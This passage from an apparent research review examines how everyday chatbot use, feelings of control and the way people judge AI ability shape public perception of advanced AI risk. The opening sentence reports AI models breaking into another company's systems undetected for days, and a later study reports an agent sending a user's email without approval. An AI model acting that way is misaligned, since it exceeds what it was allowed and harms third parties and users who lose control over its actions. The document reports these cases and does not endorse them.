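The last column matters most for advanced AI risk, because most people would not be operating the system that harmed them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the startup's staff had not started the models and could not stop them by closing a window. OpenAI did operate the models, but its ability to stop them was of little use during the several days it failed to notice the attack.

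Some people feel unable to stop using a chatbot, even though they could close it at any time. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities. The largest group, about 39% of posts, was about people's difficulty controlling their own use. That share is weak evidence about ordinary users, because one of the two communities exists to discuss chatbot addiction.

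### When the tool starts to act

If control is part of what makes chatbots feel safe, agents that act without step-by-step approval should feel riskier. The most direct evidence comes from a very small study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. Afterwards, 18 rated it riskier than a normal chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable.

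In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, including one who had told it to send the email once it was written. The researchers considered checking which version of an assignment to submit the highest-stakes task. Students wanted approval least for that task (2.40), probably because they could check the agent's answer before submitting anything.

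The loss of control may explain only part of the students' lower trust, because they also thought the agent had done the email task less well than the others. No group used a chatbot for the same tasks, so the students had to compare the agent with chatbots they remembered. The danger they had in mind was also minor, an awkward email. Still, the result is a problem for the simplest version of the claim, because these mundane demonstrations made AI seem riskier. As people move from chatbots to agents, everyday use may become less reassuring.

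Other findings suggest that people want to stay in control of AI. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people strongly preferred having AI assist them to giving it full control. Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine, reported consumer surveys in which 53% of respondents would require an AI shopping assistant to get their approval before any purchase.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran larger experiments on a related question. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one version, Corion can't turn itself on. In the other, it turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind. In the first experiment, with 254 participants, those who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI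 in general about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations). In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, the difference was only about 0.1 standard deviations. Reading about the autonomous Corion did not change support for banning advanced forms of AI in either experiment.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the largest experiment, perceived harm and support for bans correlated at 0.58. Even if all of that correlation were causal, a rise of 0.1 in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. Corion also differs from most agents because it chooses its own goals. An agent that books a flight without asking is still pursuing its user's goal.

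No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use either a chatbot or an agent that acts without approval, and then asked them about large-scale risks. The idea that control over a chatbot makes advanced AI seem less risky is therefore plausible but untested.

### Confidence in oneself and worry about others

Control also depends on skill, and people tend to rate their own skill highly. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans and found that they considered themselves better than others at using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently. The gap between how they rated themselves and others depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew, which suggests that some of their confidence was misplaced. A survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence,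 but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also found a difference between what Americans know about AI and what they think they know.

The more people rated their own ability above that of others, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT, and the more they supported teaching people to use it. This makes sense if they think the danger comes from other people's incompetence, which lessons could reduce. But being good at writing prompts doesn't protect anyone from a system that someone else runs. The survey can't show that confidence reduces support for rules, since people who dislike regulation may also like to think of themselves as competent. People who oppose rules for ChatGPT may also still support rules for more powerful systems.

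A similar gap appears in what workers expect from AI. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) analysed the answers of 5,145 employed Americans to a Pew survey from December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

The gap in the survey isn't necessarily wishful thinking. Ford argues that we can't show that a worker underestimates her risk without knowing her true risk, and nobody knows it. If AI were going to transform 40% of jobs and leave the rest alone, every worker could correctly expect a major impact on workers in general, while only 40% correctly expected one on themselves. That gap would be wider than the one in the survey, without anyone being biased. The survey question was also about impact, which could be good or bad, so the answers only loosely measure perceived risk.

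Ford therefore looked at how the gap varies with use. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers in general, 59% of heavy AI users expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of lighter users. If hands-on experience reassured people by making them feel in control, we would expect the opposite. But heavy users may have jobs that AI is more likely to change, which Ford could not rule out. ChatGPT was also only about two weeks old at the time, so most of this heavy use must have involved other kinds of AI.

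The gap extends beyond jobs. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Ford's objection applies here too, and neither survey asked people how much control they felt they had.

### Trusting the tool but not the people in charge

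People have little control over a system that someone else operates, so they have to rely on companies and governments. Questions about who controls AI can easily blur the difference between such systems and the ones people operate themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 31% of participants attributed control to the humans behind the AI, meaning both developers and users.

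Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten are not confident that companies will develop and use it responsibly. The figure for government was 62% in 2024, so distrust grew while many more people started using chatbots. Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal that suggests the answers depend partly on who is in office.

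People may trust the chatbot itself much more. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes research in which participants ranked AI chatbots second only to family doctors for trust, with elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. CIP suspects that people trust whatever has been reliable in their own experience. They have little experience of how well a company controls its systems, and published information doesn't make up for that. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading agents had public, formal safety and evaluation documents.

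The two kinds of trust can therefore push a person's judgment in opposite directions. Her control over a chatbot may make AI feel safe, while her distrust of the companies and the government makes it feel dangerous. Distrust can also lead her to oppose rules that might reduce the danger, if she expects the government to write them badly. When she tells a pollster that she opposes a new AI regulator, she may think that AI is safe or that the regulator would be useless.

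## What people infer about an AI's abilities from one everyday task

Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can judge the recipes but has to guess what else it can do. The second link of the claim predicts that she will underestimate its other abilities. Experiments on such guesses suggest that people judge AI much as they would judge another person, which makes them underestimate it at some tasks and overestimate it at others.

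### Judging AI like a person

If a new accountant can't work out 15% of 200, her manager will worry about the rest of her work. If she can't solve a differential equation, he learns very little, because most accountants couldn't either. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) model this reasoning in *Human Learning about AI* and propose that people also apply it to AI. They call this human projection, which means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI.

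In the model, every person or AI has a hidden ability, and every task has a difficulty. The probability of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. An observer sees successes and failures and works backwards to the ability. A success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. None of this is peculiar to AI, and the designers of school tests use similar models to score pupils. Projection comes in when the observer decides how difficult a task is for an AI:

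perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI.

If λ is 0, she knows how hard the task is for AI, and if λ is 1, she judges that difficulty entirely by how hard the task is for people.

Projecting human difficulty onto AI does no harm when a task is about as hard for AI as it is for people, but the two difficulties can differ greatly. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school course in operations management, yet miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Anyone who can spell the word can count its letters, so the mistake became a popular joke about how stupid AI is. But language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter. This makes counting letters awkward for them and doesn't affect how well they handle a business problem.

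Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. One success doesn't establish that a model has an ability, and a model that has it can still perform badly because of how it splits up text, how the question is formatted or what limits are placed on the answer.

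### 414 mathematics problems

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people does not predict how well an AI does. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. Then they gave the problems to ChatGPT, which in August 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, a model now very old. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those almost everybody could solve.

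Next, 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned a small bonus for accuracy, and neither knew about the other. The average estimate was 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for the person. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate barely changed. Participants therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

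As the problems got harder, the estimates fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux traced part of this difference to a belief that machines are good at mathematics. Among the most optimistic tenth of participants judging a person, the estimates fell in almost the same way as for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

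In the last part, about 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the model predicts, a success raised the estimate more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. Difficulty made a bigger difference for successes. On Dreyfuss and Raux's figures, success on a problem that 90% of people fail raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on one that 10% fail, while failure on the easier problem lowered it by only about 6 points more than failure on the harder one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that successes on hard problems impress people than that failures on easy problems lower their opinion of the AI.

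A user who knows little about how AI works may do best to start from what she knows about people, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection an error. How far it misleads her depends on whether the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for current models, and the GPT-3.5 results can't settle that. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI's output on text-based tasks from their jobs. AI's success rate fell from 67% on tasks that take a person about six minutes to 44% on tasks that take about five days. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, but a job hundreds of times longer evidently isn't hundreds of times harder for AI. Someone who expects AI to manage the short jobs and fail at the long ones would often be wrong.

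### A helper called Morgan

If people infer a single ability from whatever they see, they should find it hard to accept that an AI is better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. After each choice, they learned whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Someone who judges entirely by a single level of ability would never settle on this policy, because after seeing the AI beat people at hard problems, she would expect it to beat them at easy ones too.

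Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo, whose answers appeared on the screen as though someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box" that the researchers described without reference to anything human. At the end, 34% of those with Morgan chose the AI for every kind of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group.

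These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also made people less likely to choose the AI for everything, but it did not make them more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they told the second sample that the problems were at grade-school and high-school level. Their explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the first results, so the improvement in people's choices needs another test.

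Most chatbots resemble Morgan more than the black box. If a friendly assistant suggests a substitute for buttermilk, users may assume it has the abilities of a helpful person who cooks well, and not suspect that it might also be able to break into a company's servers. The experiment did not test this inference, since all its tasks were mathematics problems.

### Car seats and baby food

Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment gives stronger evidence about silly mistakes. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are good answers to different questions. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of equally useless answers to the same question, where one misunderstanding seemed much more human than the other. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey once explained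 where in the car to install a seat, and another time discussed brands of baby food.

The participants were 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or hoped to have one. Each saw the chatbot Dewey give three useful answers and then two useless ones. One group saw more reasonable, humanlike mistakes than the other. Both groups thought less of Dewey afterwards, but the drop was larger among those who saw the less humanlike mistakes, by 80% for the estimated share of questions it gets right and by 75% for trust. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Dewey was the choice of 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes and 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) used the chatbot.

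Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so people who gave up on it over the baby food probably made a mistake. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" could put people off in the same way. But participants lowered their opinion of Dewey at the job they had just watched it do. This is much weaker evidence that people would underestimate what a more advanced system could do in a laboratory or on a company's network.

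### How far one answer carries

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how far people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

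When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. They also used the model to predict how people would react to pairs nobody had seen. It predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer about a TV sitcom would not affect what people expect in arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect what they expect in advanced chemistry, while a wrong one often would. Human projection implies this difference, since most people can answer the question about colour.

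The results fit the claim poorly. A recipe is about as unrelated to a cyberattack as a sitcom is to arithmetic, so getting a good recipe from an AI may not change people's view of its hacking skills. People who think AI is bad at hacking probably thought so before they asked for the recipe.

Vafa and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence. They scored eight language models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 scored best when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, but worst when misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice. It fell to last because people expected too much of it after seeing it answer well. The gap between it and the best model was tiny, though (0.379 against 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the expectations came from the trained model, not directly from people.

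People may generalise more when they use one system for a while. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI had a fixed accuracy in each task. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified.

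Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would judge an AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because an AI that is good at grammar is probably more likely to be good at travel planning than one that is bad at grammar. In the experiments, good work on an everyday task raised people's expectations for other tasks, so a chatbot that handles emails well should make people think slightly more of AI's other abilities. Successful everyday use can fail to correct people's tendency to underrate AI's abilities, but these experiments give no reason to think that it creates that tendency.

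An advertisement might be different. A viewer could assume that a company advertises the best thing its product can do, so a product shown making a shopping list can't do much else. That assumption would be reasonable for most products, but none of these experiments tested whether viewers make it.

### Why easy tasks stop showing progress

A simple version of the model shows how little people can learn from an everyday success. Suppose that

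P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

An observer watches an AI attempt either an easy task of difficulty 0 or a hard one of difficulty 5. The AI has either ability 3 or a much stronger ability of 6, and she at first gives each a 50% chance. The last two rows of the table show how she should revise that chance after a single attempt.

| | Easy task (difficulty 0) | Hard task (difficulty 5) |
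|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ability 3 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Success rate at ability 6 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| Chance that it is the stronger AI, after a success | 51% | 86% |
| Chance that it is the stronger AI, after a failure | 5% | 23% |

A success on the easy task raises her estimate from 50% to 51%. She would need about 40 easy successes in a row to learn as much as from one hard success. If a new model then raises ability from 6 to 9, the success rate on the hard task rises from 0.73 to 0.98, but on the easy task it rises only from 0.998 to 0.9999. A person who uses AI only for the easy task will not notice the change.

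*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares an AI to an athlete who can jump two metres and so will fail at three. The comparison works only because someone has measured her at a demanding height. Someone who has only seen her step over a kerb can't tell whether she could clear one metre or two.

People can also underestimate an AI when they see it miscount letters. Suppose that counting letters has difficulty 0 for people but difficulty 5 for AI. After seeing a mistake, an observer who knows this should lower her estimate of the chance that she is watching the stronger AI from 50% to 23%. An observer who assumes the task is as easy for AI as for people will use the column for difficulty 0 and lower her estimate to 5%.

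Some progress on easy tasks is still visible. The weaker AI fails about once in 21 attempts and the stronger one about once in 400, so a user who kept a record of every email would eventually notice the difference, though probably few people keep one. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a 67% success rate on its shortest tasks, which suggests that some ordinary work is also still hard enough to show progress. Everyday tasks stop showing progress once models do them well, and models already draft polite emails well.

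### What most users never see

Most people give AI easy tasks. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a large September 2025 study of consumer use, found that most conversations were about everyday tasks. Many people also use the free versions. According to Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, card data from PNC Bank suggest that only about 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription, while Bank of America put the share among its own customers at about 3%. These figures don't count people whose employers pay for their access.

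AI's work on hard tasks looks very different. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered the proof while "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

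MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search for the proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995 in a 129-page paper that took other mathematicians months to verify.

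AI can also do long stretches of less exotic work. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, judged in September that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". He had one of them reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D. Without a floor plan, the model worked out the rooms from videos, photographs and two catalogues, read the book spines frame by frame, and placed about 5,000 books on the shelves. It labelled each placement as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick is an expert user who picked examples he found fun, so they show what the models can do for someone skilled, not what a typical user would get.

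A home user could try something this ambitious, but she would first have to suspect it might work. If she thinks of the chatbot as a recipe book, she has no reason to try, so she never sees the evidence that would change her mind. Mathematical proofs and 3D libraries are not dangerous in themselves, but they show how little a person can tell about the best current systems from the emails a chatbot writes for her.

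### Two meanings of "AI effect"

Even when people hear that an AI has done something difficult, they may decide that the task never needed intelligence. Computer scientists call this the AI effect. One of them, Larry Tesler, said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, described how each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this wasn't really thinking.

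People who stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it will never credit a machine with intelligence. But they don't necessarily underestimate what AI can do. Someone can insist that Claude did no thinking about the Riemann hypothesis and still accept that the hypothesis now has a proof. They underestimate AI only if they also conclude that it will fail at the next task because the last one didn't take intelligence.

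The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin use the same name for a different effect. In five studies with 5,111 participants, they examined which traits people consider essential to being human. They distinguished traits that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, from those that seem distinctively human, such as humour, personality and beliefs. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about a different subject, such as trees, or read nothing. In a summary for SPSP, an association of psychologists, Santoro and Monin report that those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. In one study, merely mentioning AI advances was enough to produce this effect.

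This does not prove that the older AI effect exists. Santoro and Monin asked what makes someone human, not what counts as intelligence or what AI can do. A person may think humour is central to being human and still think logic takes great intelligence. If people downgraded every ability that machines acquire, participants who had read about AI might also have rated logic and language as less essential, but they did not. The studies also took place before ChatGPT became widely known. The pattern that McCorduck and Tesler noticed may well be real, but the evidence for it is still largely anecdotal.

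### When people expect too much

The public may well overestimate AI, because companies advertise their best results, journalists report what is new, and users share what astonishes them. Suppose an AI succeeds at a spectacular task one time in ten, and 1,000 people each try it once. About 100 succeed and post the result, while the other 900 post nothing. People who follow AI online see 100 successes and no failures, and may conclude that the AI can do the task reliably.

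A case from August 2026 shows how quickly people can exaggerate an AI's result. An unreleased version of Claude made an advance on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic stated that Claude had not been able to resolve the hypothesis itself, but a bigger story spread anyway, and Scientific American published an article titled *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. The correction was right at the time, but readers who took it to mean that AI was nowhere near such a result would soon have been wrong, because Alpöge released the proof three months later.

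People can also expect too much of an AI they are using themselves. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants who reviewed an AI's answers to questions about physical surroundings often assumed that wrong answers were right, and sometimes doubted their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions an experiment in which access to GPT-4 made management consultants do worse at a task that looked similar to ones GPT-4 handled well. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who overestimate an AI put in less effort and check its work less, while others turn against forecasting algorithms after watching them make mistakes, even if the algorithm still beats a human forecaster.

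Whether a person expects too much or too little of AI probably depends on what she has seen and what she is judging. She is likely to expect too little if she uses AI only for easy jobs, remembers one ridiculous mistake, or last tried it several models ago. She is likely to expect too much if she knows AI mainly from headlines and advertisements, or can't check its answers. Many people still don't use chatbots, so their beliefs must come from what they read and hear. A person can also make both errors in one sitting, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did when they expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

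Difficult tasks matter more than easy ones for the risks of advanced AI. Finding an unknown flaw in a company's software or designing a pathogen is very hard for people, so anyone who assumes that such tasks are just as hard for AI will underestimate its abilities. Selective publicity raises people's estimates, because it shows them AI's successes on the hardest tasks, which they would never have attempted.

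## How regular use of AI changes concern about it

People can know what AI can do and still worry less about it the more they use it. They may come to like it, and people tend to think things they like are safe. They may also have used it hundreds of times without being harmed. Psychologists studied both effects long before chatbots existed, and since 2023 several teams have tested whether using AI makes people less concerned.

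### Why useful things feel safe

People usually see an activity as less risky when they see it as more beneficial. They rate vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes the other way round. But risk and benefit are separate matters, and in the world at large they tend to rise together if anything, because people ban or give up activities that are very dangerous and do little good. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the pattern in people's ratings depended on how much they liked the activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low.

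One explanation for this pattern is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut based on "affect", the psychologists' word for a good or bad feeling. People judge both the risks and the benefits of something from their overall feeling about it, rather than working out each separately.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea in two experiments. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, hurrying them should strengthen the link between judgments of low risk and high benefit. Fifty-four Australian psychology students rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and benefit. About half had only 5.2 seconds per rating. The correlation between risk and benefit across students averaged −0.37 for those in a hurry and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 for the hurried students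 and close to zero for the others.

The second experiment is closer to the claim about AI. In it, 219 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text dealt only with risks or only with benefits. Some students read that nuclear power does not depend on a shrinking supply of fossil fuels, which has no bearing on accidents. Yet the texts that praised a technology's benefits lowered its average risk rating for all three technologies. Information about risk also changed ratings of benefits. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

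Individual results varied widely around these averages. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between risk and benefit. However, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. This exception matters little for everyday AI, because a chatbot that drafts a good email shows its user a benefit.

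Judging AI by feeling could badly mislead people, because the same ability often makes it both useful and dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in. AI's benefits and risks may therefore grow together as it improves, but people who judge by feeling would notice the benefits and lower their estimate of the risks.

### What five hundred safe uses can hide

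People also learn about risks from what happens to them. The leaflet in a packet of medicine lists the side effects and how common they are, but someone deciding whether to back up her computer has to rely on her memory of how often it has failed. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues drew this distinction in 2004 in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. People who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, while those who learn the odds from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are.

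Barron and Erev had seen the same tendency in experiments a year earlier. In one, people chose again and again between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. People took the gamble 60% of the time, even though it loses slightly more on average (3.2 per round). The certain loss is like a precaution, such as reading a chatbot's email before sending it, which takes a minute every time. Skipping the check does no harm until an email contains something terrible.

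Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose that each use of an AI has a probability *p* of causing some harm, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is

P(no harm) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 500, this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so about 61% of users have never seen the harm after 500 uses. The table gives the share for other values of *p* and *n*.

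| Probability of harm per use | After 50 uses | After 500 uses | After 5,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

A harm in the bottom row could still matter a great deal. If people made a billion requests a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day, but almost no one would know about it from their own use.

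Individual users can misjudge how often an AI causes incidents, even though their combined experience is accurate. If 1,000 people each use the AI 500 times and each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident, they should see about 500 incidents in total. But about 606 of them see none and may think the AI is safer than it is. The other 394 see at least one, and someone who sees exactly one would estimate the rate at 1 in 500, twice its true value. A poll of these people would find most of them relaxed and the rest alarmed, although they had all used the same system.

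Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people who learn from experience neglect rare events because their experience happens not to include them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that this is only part of the explanation. If people neglect an AI harm only because they haven't experienced it, news about other people's bad experiences should correct this. If they also give too little weight to harms they have experienced, a user whose chatbot once invented a legal case may soon go back to trusting its citations without checking them.

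### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

The best evidence that using AI lowers concern comes from an experiment in the United Kingdom. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. They randomly assigned 504 to do three tasks with ChatGPT and 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged which of two texts about a universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law-school admission test. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the top tenth of each group earned a bonus.

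Afterwards, both groups answered questions about AI, their jobs and the role of government.

| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
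| AI, software or a robot will probably replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 points (not significant) |
| I will probably lose my job because of poor technological skills | 9.2% | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The standard errors are about three points for the first four statements, so the true drop in the share who saw a serious threat could plausibly be from 4 to 16 points. Even a 4-point drop would be notable after half an hour of office work. Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would worry more about their jobs and think worse of AI.

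People saw more benefit in AI and less danger, as the affect heuristic predicts. The answers about jobs may fit this pattern too. The share who saw a threat to humanity fell by about a fifth, and the share who expected AI to replace their job fell by about a seventh. The second share started much lower, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. The arithmetic of rare events explains the result less well, because one more uneventful session adds little to the experience of people who already had ChatGPT accounts.

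Another possible explanation is a capability discount: some people may have stopped seeing AI as a threat because they had watched it closely and were unimpressed. At the end of the survey, participants wrote what they thought was most important in dealing with AI's effects on work. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the limitations of current AI and slightly less about job losses. One example answer on limitations described AI's usefulness as "extremely limited" because it only imitates what a good response looks like. But the shift towards limitations was only about 1.4 percentage points, and the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT for the tasks rated it useful or very useful. They also wrote no less about safety and ethics than the others did.

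Using ChatGPT made people 0.21 points more supportive, on a five-point scale, of the government ensuring training for everyone who wants it, so it did not turn them against government in general. The evidence that it also raised support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits was weaker, and the abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), mentions only policies that help people into work. The researchers think that participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about others who might lose out. They proposed this explanation after their predictions failed, so it needs a separate test. The same people also became less keen on limiting AI, which is more relevant to oversight.

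An unrepresentative sample weakens the experiment. Everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not build ChatGPT into the survey. YouGov had asked 34,211 people about ChatGPT that spring, and only 5,350 had accounts. About two-thirds of the participants were men, and nearly four-fifths had degrees. Most were still beginners, since only 30% used ChatGPT weekly and 23% never used it. Leaving out the frequent users gave similar results. Haslberger and colleagues expect that complete novices would react more strongly. That is plausible, but people who had avoided ChatGPT because they distrusted it might have reacted quite differently.

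Participants also answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. It may have worn off within days, or grown as people kept using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT of July 2023 was also far weaker than today's. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that the results reflect that early stage, and that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful. Many of those who had just used ChatGPT were still concerned. About 58% wanted the government to limit some forms of AI, and about 39% saw a serious threat to humanity.

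### A computer for a boss

A larger experiment in the United States found no such effect, though it involved a very different encounter with AI. In February 2023, researchers began surveying workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and 1,502 completed the study. Each worker learned that either an algorithm or a member of staff had judged whether they suited a task that paid $3. Those judged unsuitable got a task that paid $1. Both groups actually did the same work, rating how positive or negative eight expert comments were. Some workers read comments about AI, either mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable, and others read comments about fashion.

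Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. Having an algorithm as a boss made no measurable difference to their answers, even when it had denied them the better-paid task. Workers with an algorithm for a boss had noticed it, though. They were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job, and one objected that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally".

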